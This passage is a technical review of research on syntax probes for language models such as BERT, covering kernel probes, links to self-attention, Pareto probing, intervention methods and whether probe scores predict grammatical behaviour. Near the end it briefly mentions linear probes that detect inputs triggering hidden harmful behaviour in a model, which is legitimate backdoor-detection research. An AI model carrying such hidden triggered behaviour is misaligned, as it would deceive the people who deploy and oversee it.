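The argument does not cover the polynomial and sigmoid kernels, whose distances depend on where the two vectors lie as well as on how far apart they are. For example, with d = 2 and c = 0, the polynomial distance is 0 between the transformed values 1 and −1 and 1 between 0 and 1, even though 1 and −1 are farther apart under the linear distance.

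A polynomial probe could thus find trees that no linear probe can. It beat the linear baseline on UUAS in English and Tamil, but the RBF probe did better in both languages, so some linear transformation must also do better. The polynomial probe's DSpr was the highest of any probe in the experiment, at 0.7635 in English and 0.5776 in Tamil. These scores are the paper's best evidence for non-linear encoding, although a better-trained linear probe might match them.

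### How training could produce the gain

If the RBF distance cannot produce new trees, the gain must come from a better **B**. White and colleagues gave most of the explanation when they discussed the fall in DSpr. The RBF distance flattens out as vectors move apart, so training has little effect on pairs that are already distant. In the example above, a small increase in squared linear distance changes the RBF distance about seven times as much when the squared distance is 1 as when it is 3. The RBF loss therefore concentrates on nearby words, and those words determine which links enter the tree.

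A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs, of which only 19 are links. The original loss also trains the linear probe to match the other 171 distances, and it counts an error of one link equally whether the true distance is 1 or 9. With the RBF loss, the probe only needs to place distant words far apart. The RBF loss should therefore improve UUAS but lower DSpr somewhat, as happened in English, Finnish and Korean.

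Hall Maudslay and colleagues had already shown that changing the loss can have this effect without a kernel. They kept the matrix **B** and the linear distance but trained with a loss from a parser. This loss adds up the distances along the true tree and subtracts the total for the minimum spanning tree, so it reaches zero when the two trees match. The probe then only has to place linked words near each other and other words far apart. UUAS rose in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, and DSpr fell in all nine. White and colleagues followed the same experimental design, and their kernel raised UUAS by 4.8 points in English.

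Regularisation may also have contributed to the improvement. In their abstract, White and colleagues credit the RBF kernel "in conjunction with regularization", but they do not state whether they regularised the linear baseline or which penalty they used with each kernel. They describe the baseline as a re-implementation of Hewitt and Manning's probe, whose published objective contains no regularisation penalty. If they regularised only the kernel probes, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the kernel.

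This matters most in Tamil, where the treebank has only a few hundred sentences. With BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, **B** can have almost 590,000 entries, so an unpenalised probe could easily overfit. The RBF kernel's largest gain was in Tamil, where the polynomial kernel also gained 5.9 points.

White and colleagues don't report two simple checks that would help to separate these explanations. One is to score the matrices from the RBF probes with the linear distance, which should reproduce the RBF results exactly. The other is to train the linear probe with the same penalties as the RBF probe.

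Testing for non-linear encoding itself would require a different design. White and colleagues apply **B** first and then the kernel, but a probe can also transform the vectors non-linearly before it learns a distance, as *Kernel-based Distance Metric Learning in the Output Space* (2013) describes. This transformation could bring together words that no choice of **B** alone would place near each other, so the equal-ranking argument would not apply. It could also make the probe much more flexible, so the experimenter would again have to ask whether the probe itself had learned the task.

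### A reformulation in 2024

Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, said they could not reproduce the kernel probes because White and colleagues had not explained how to compute the distance. This is puzzling, since the 2021 paper gives the formula. Pal and Pawar instead applied a non-linear function to each word's transformed vector and measured the distance between the results. On BERT's last layer, their RBF probe reached a UUAS of 69.71, compared with 66.65 for the linear probe. For the large version of BERT, the scores were 60.77 and 60.10.

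These results do not replicate the original experiment, because the probe is different. As written, the original probe's RBF function turns each word into a single number, exp(−‖**Bh**‖² / 2σ²). If every word is a point on a line, the minimum spanning tree is a chain in which no word has more than two neighbours, so "asked" could not have its three neighbours. The original code may have applied the function to each dimension separately, which would avoid the problem.

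### The proposed link to self-attention

White and colleagues offered a further explanation for the RBF kernel's success, which is that it resembles BERT's attention mechanism. Attention is how BERT combines information from different words. It multiplies one word's vector by a matrix **Q** to get a query and another word's vector by a matrix **K** to get a key. The weight that word j gives to word i is proportional to:

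exp((**Kh**ᵢ) · (**Qh**ⱼ) / √m)

where m is the number of dimensions in the query and key.

To get from this to the RBF kernel, White and colleagues assumed that **K** and **Q** are the same matrix **B** and that all the transformed vectors have length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their dot product. If σ² = √m, the RBF kernel becomes:

exp(−1/√m) · exp((**Bh**ᵢ) · (**Bh**ⱼ) / √m)

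The first factor is the same for every pair of words, so it cancels out when attention scales its weights to add up to 1. The second factor is the attention formula. The algebra is correct, and *Online Vector Quantized Attention* (2026) uses the same step to derive attention from Gaussian (RBF) kernel regression.

The assumption about length is easy to relax, but distance alone then no longer determines which words receive the most attention. *DiScoFormer* (2025) proves that if the matrix combining keys and queries is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, attention equals an RBF kernel in which each word has an extra weight that grows with the length of its vector. Ignoring the √m scaling, a word whose squared length is 4 gets about 4.5 times the weight of an equally distant word whose squared length is 1.

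The assumption that **K** equals **Q** is more doubtful, because it would make the raw score between a verb and its object the same in both directions, which BERT's training does not require. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) measured the symmetry of the combined matrix in many models. A fully symmetric matrix scores 1 on their scale, and random matrices score close to 0. The median across layers was 0.51 for the standard-size BERT and 0.44 for the large one. The base version of XLM-R, another multilingual model trained to predict missing words, also scored 0.51. The assumption is therefore partly true of models like BERT, but it fails for models that generate text from left to right, such as the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, which scored 0.00.

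White and colleagues also had to explain why attention should matter for vectors from the last layer, which don't feed into another attention layer. They pointed to BERT's skip connections, which carry each layer's input forward so that the layer only adds a correction to it. The final vectors should therefore be organised much like the earlier ones. This is plausible, but they did not probe the earlier layers to check.

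Even if all these assumptions held, the likeness would not favour the RBF probe over the linear one. An attention head that weighted words by an RBF kernel would give the most weight to the words nearest under the linear distance, and a linear probe with the same **B** would rank the words identically. White and colleagues suggested that simpler distances may roughly approximate the RBF one, but the linear distance ranks word pairs exactly as the RBF distance does.

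Testing the kernel on ELMo could help decide between the explanations, because ELMo has no self-attention but encodes trees nearly as well as BERT by Hewitt and Manning's measure (its first contextual layer had a UUAS of 77.0). The kernel should help less on ELMo than on BERT if it works because it resembles attention, and about as much if it works because its loss concentrates on nearby words.

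## What a successful probe shows about the model

When a probe recovers most of a sentence's tree from BERT's vectors, a researcher might draw any of four conclusions, and each needs different evidence:

- A probe can compute the tree from the vectors. Accuracy on held-out sentences is enough to show this, but the conclusion is weak. If the vectors identify the sentence, a large enough probe can compute anything that the sentence determines.
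- The tree is easy to extract. The researcher has to show that small or tightly restricted probes are still accurate, and that the same probes do worse on baselines. Pareto curves address this claim.
- The vectors have a particular geometry, such as squared distances that match distances in the tree. She has to compare this geometry with others, using a score that can tell them apart. UUAS cannot tell the RBF distance from the linear one.
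- BERT uses the tree. She has to change what the vectors encode about the tree and check that BERT's predictions change as expected.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes two ways to test whether a model uses a property. In amnesic probing, the experimenter deletes what a probe reads. If a linear probe separates singular from plural nouns along a direction **w**, she replaces each vector **h** with:

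**h** − (**h** · **w** / ‖**w**‖²) **w**

If deleting the component along the probe's direction **w** makes the model choose the wrong verb forms more often, that component contributed to its choices. If nothing changes, the model may still use the property, because it may store a second copy elsewhere. Deletion can also damage other information that lies along **w**. Activation patching instead copies the component from one sentence's activations into another's to check whether the output shifts to match.

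### Saphra's criticism of probes

In her thesis, Saphra wrote that a single probe's accuracy cannot show whether a vector contains a property, since the vector would contain it in any case. She added that accuracy also cannot show whether the model uses the property, since a vector can contain a property that the model doesn't use. She cited Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found that probes often detect properties a model does not need for its task.

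Saphra's main objection, that accuracy does not show how a representation is organised, also applies to a whole Pareto curve. She asked what it means to a human that a one-layer classifier can extract part of speech, and complained that researchers rarely discuss the implications of finding that a model encodes a property linearly. The objection is fair if the aim is to understand how the space is organised, but weaker against claims about how easily a property can be extracted, which *Pareto Probing* measured.

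A structural probe gives a more interpretable result because its distances have a stated meaning. But Saphra noted that it also assumes one well-understood geometry, which a complex network may not follow. She considered similarity methods more flexible, including SVCCA, which she had already used, and representational similarity analysis. In the latter, the experimenter chooses a similarity measure for each of two views of the same words, such as distance in the tree and the cosine between vectors, and then computes the rank correlation between the two measures over pairs of words.

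Saphra saw it as an advantage that rank correlation ignores scale, which means a measure correlates perfectly with its own logarithm. For the same reason, neither this method nor DSpr could distinguish the linear distance from the RBF distance.

Finding a pattern that resembles syntax does not show that the model uses it either. In a section called "The Perils of Creationism", Saphra warned that apparent syntactic patterns might be left over from strategies the model followed early in training, or might be side effects that do not affect its predictions. She drew an analogy with the cuckoo. Europeans long thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was a generous host, and it would have been hard to recognise that the bird was being tricked without considering how the cuckoo's role evolved. A researcher who studies only the finished model could make a similar mistake.

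Saphra returned to this argument in a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, which is about interpretability but does not discuss probes. Her example was image classifiers in which single neurons respond strongly to one class, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but classifiers do better when researchers prevent them from developing during training. Saphra said such properties may be "vestigial".

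She also argued that interventions on a finished model can mislead. Suppose switching off a neuron makes a model worse at French. The neuron may interact strongly with many other parts of the model, so the damage does not show that the neuron's function was to produce French. This also applies to amnesic probing, since deleting a direction from a vector could disturb whatever later layers compute from it.

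Saphra recommended checking whether a structure and an ability appear together during training. In one masked language model (one that, like BERT, predicts missing words), a type of internal structure developed first, and the model then quickly improved at difficult grammar. She also recommended comparing many training runs that start from different random weights, to see whether structure and behaviour vary together.

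Timing and correlation do not rule out a common cause. The experiment with the image classifiers is stronger evidence because researchers changed the training. But such work is difficult on large models because companies rarely release intermediate versions and even more rarely release several training runs.

### A probe with the shape of an attention head

Testing what a model's own components could extract can bring a probe closer to showing what the model uses. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a probe should have exactly the same architecture as the component that receives the vectors. Saphra was not involved, but the proposal addresses a problem that *Pareto Probing* left open, because it uses the model's design to limit the probe's complexity.

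They applied the principle to attention heads, the only components of a transformer such as BERT that can access several words at once. Their probe has query and key matrices like those of a head, but the experimenter starts them from random values and trains them on a treebank. The probe scores a tree by multiplying the attention weights of all its links, and dividing this score by the total for every possible tree of the sentence gives the tree's probability. The experimenter can then measure, in bits, how much the best probe of this shape reduces the uncertainty about the correct tree.

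Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average. These are the most that the probe extracted from any layer of each model:

| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of the estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The total comes from a deep network they trained for the purpose, so the shares are approximate. They found similar patterns in Basque, Tamil and Turkish.

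*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* also included the control that *Pareto Probing* lacked, an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture. The probe could not extract most of the syntax tree from the untrained model's vectors. This is good evidence that training makes syntax more accessible to an attention head.

A version of the probe with identical query and key matrices extracted at most 23 bits in English, 5 fewer than the version with separate matrices. White and colleagues had assumed identical matrices when they compared their RBF kernel to attention, and the difference suggests how much information a probe misses under that assumption. Some of the difference may reflect the number of parameters, because separate matrices give the probe twice as many. But a real attention head has separate matrices, so the larger probe is the right one for measuring what a head could extract.

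In the last experiment, Pimentel and colleagues kept the trained weights of BERT's attention heads and built trees from the resulting attention. No head's attention closely resembled a syntax tree. BERT may still use syntax, since several heads might each handle a few grammatical relations. But the result does show that a head's ability to recover the tree, given suitable weights, is poor evidence that any head in the trained model does so. Pimentel and colleagues left open whether the models use this syntactic information.

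### Interventions have a complexity problem too

Researchers often rely on interventions to determine whether a model uses a property. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that an intervention can succeed for the same reason as a large probe, a reason that reveals little about the model. Pimentel, a joint first author of *Pareto Probing*, also co-wrote this paper.

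In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm and tests whether a network implements it. One task studied this way is completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores only whether the person giving is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name.

To test the algorithm, the experimenter trains an invertible map that rearranges the network's vector so that one part of the result should hold the stored fact. She runs the network on the sentence above and on another in which the first person named does the giving. Then she copies the relevant part of the second vector into the first, reverses the map and lets the network finish. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage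 of held-out cases in which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between a network and any algorithm that solves its task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same vector.
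- At every layer, some vector would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each vector identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can send each vector to one that makes the network give the required answer for that input. The earlier argument that an unrestricted probe measures only what a sentence determines also relies on the assumption that no two inputs share a vector.

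The theorem does not cover networks with random weights, since they do not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested such networks in experiments on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% intervention accuracy on the names task. The trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but the researchers could still match the algorithm to them, though less accurately than before training. A perfect score therefore cannot show that a model has learned the algorithm.

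The results for maps of different sizes are more informative, because the complexity needed for a match fell as the model learned. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map achieved nearly perfect accuracy throughout training and even before training began. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect accuracy only later. A linear map came close only for the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly tracked the model's own performance.

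The largest map's score looked the same before and after training, but comparing maps of different sizes showed a change. This supports the approach of *Pareto Probing* and fits Saphra's advice to watch training. But Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify giving the linear result more weight. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

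Testing whether the map generalises is a partial check. When the training and test sentences used different names, the non-linear map had low accuracy on the test set, apparently because it had learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read the stored fact. Testing on new names would therefore have exposed this reliance on particular names, which an ordinary held-out set did not.

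Sutter and colleagues cite *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* among papers that present strong evidence for non-linear encoding. The paper's main result is not such evidence, because a linear probe can produce every tree that the RBF probe finds. Sutter and colleagues' own theorem and experiments do not depend on the citation.

### Whether probe scores predict grammatical behaviour

If syntax probes measure something that models use, models with higher probe scores might also be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Christopher Manning, who co-created the structural probe, was a co-author.

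The researchers trained three syntax probes on each model: the original structural probe, a variant that rotates the vectors and rescales each dimension, and a probe that predicts each word's head. A control probe predicted how similar in meaning two words of the same part of speech were, using distances between non-contextual word vectors. It was meant to detect whether a model simply had better vectors overall.

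For grammatical behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 test suites of 1,000 sentence pairs each. In every pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other contains an error, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They then tested whether a model's probe score on the grammatical sentences predicted its share of correct pairs:

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
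|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotated and rescaled | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

None of these relationships was statistically significant, but a study of 32 models could miss a modest one. The figures for the structural probe imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.30 for the slope, so ten extra points of UUAS might go with three extra points on BLiMP, or with none. These figures are too imprecise to support the conclusion that probe scores do "not at all" predict performance.

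Among BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement, such as matching "herself" to "the girl", had a significant relationship with a syntax probe. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that this relationship was spurious, partly because the control probe also predicted one phenomenon, irregular word forms. But the relationship remained significant when they added the control probe to the analysis (p = 0.040 for the structural probe), so the control doesn't explain it, though it may still be due to chance.

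An overall tree score might not show whether the probe found the one link that matters for a particular error. Agarwal and colleagues therefore checked whether the structural probe found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb, in four difficult suites. In three of them, for most models, about 40–60% of cases were ones where the probe found the link but the model chose the wrong sentence, or the reverse. They also compared the UUAS of sentences from pairs that a model got right with those it got wrong. At least five models had significantly higher scores on the pairs they got right in only 8 of the 67 suites.

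These results give little reason to substitute a probe score for a test of a model's grammar. They are weaker evidence about whether models use syntax, because Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the vectors, and a model could use syntactic information that is hard to extract with a linear probe.

### Sentences that mislead syntax probes

Probes make systematic mistakes of their own. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They also trained polar probes, which use both the distance and the angle between words to recover the direction and type of each link. They tested the probes on ordinary text and on 80,000 generated sentences in which they could vary one feature at a time.

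Distance between words in the sentence had a large effect on the probe's accuracy. The researchers inserted adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", and measured how often the probe still linked the two. At a distance of three words, accuracy had already fallen by about 40 percentage points. The probe was also less accurate on links deep in the tree. At a depth of ten on ordinary text, it did no better than distances between the untransformed vectors.

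Nouns between the subject and verb caused further errors. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe was wrong more often than right. It tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat" and miss the link between "by" and "cat". It did worse when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form. Errors on these sentences were somewhat less common with BERT-large, perhaps because it can use context from both directions. Word predictability made little difference.

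The probes still found links far more accurately than a baseline that used only the distance between words. Diego-Simón and colleagues gave several possible reasons for the errors. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, which may bias the probe toward short links. The model may also encode syntax non-linearly or incompletely, and only incomplete encoding would be a failure of the model.

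These errors could explain some of the disagreement that Agarwal and colleagues found. A model might choose the right verb form while the probe links the verb to an intervening noun. An average such as UUAS can hide these errors, because a probe that favours nearby words will get many ordinary links right.

### Advice on probe complexity in 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends probes mainly for detecting information and for suggesting hypotheses to test with interventions. Detection does not require knowing whether the model uses that information. For example, the survey describes linear probes that almost perfectly identified inputs that would trigger hidden harmful behaviour in a model. Saphra is one of the survey's 27 authors, so its advice is not necessarily her view.

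The survey advises researchers to use the simplest probe that works unless they can justify a larger one. It also recommends using control tasks, comparing results with those of probes trained on random representations, and weighing accuracy against complexity with description length. Its discussion of complexity does not mention Pareto curves. The comparison with random representations needs care because, as Saphra's thesis explained, random word vectors can make a simple task easier for a probe.

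The survey cites Sutter and colleagues to warn that a very flexible probe may construct a property from noise, and suggests that small test sets let such results pass as real. It also says that a probe's low accuracy does not prove that a property is absent, which is consistent with Saphra's point that a network's inner layers need not suit a linear classifier. If a linear probe fails and an MLP succeeds, the survey advises researchers to validate the result before claiming that the model encodes the property.
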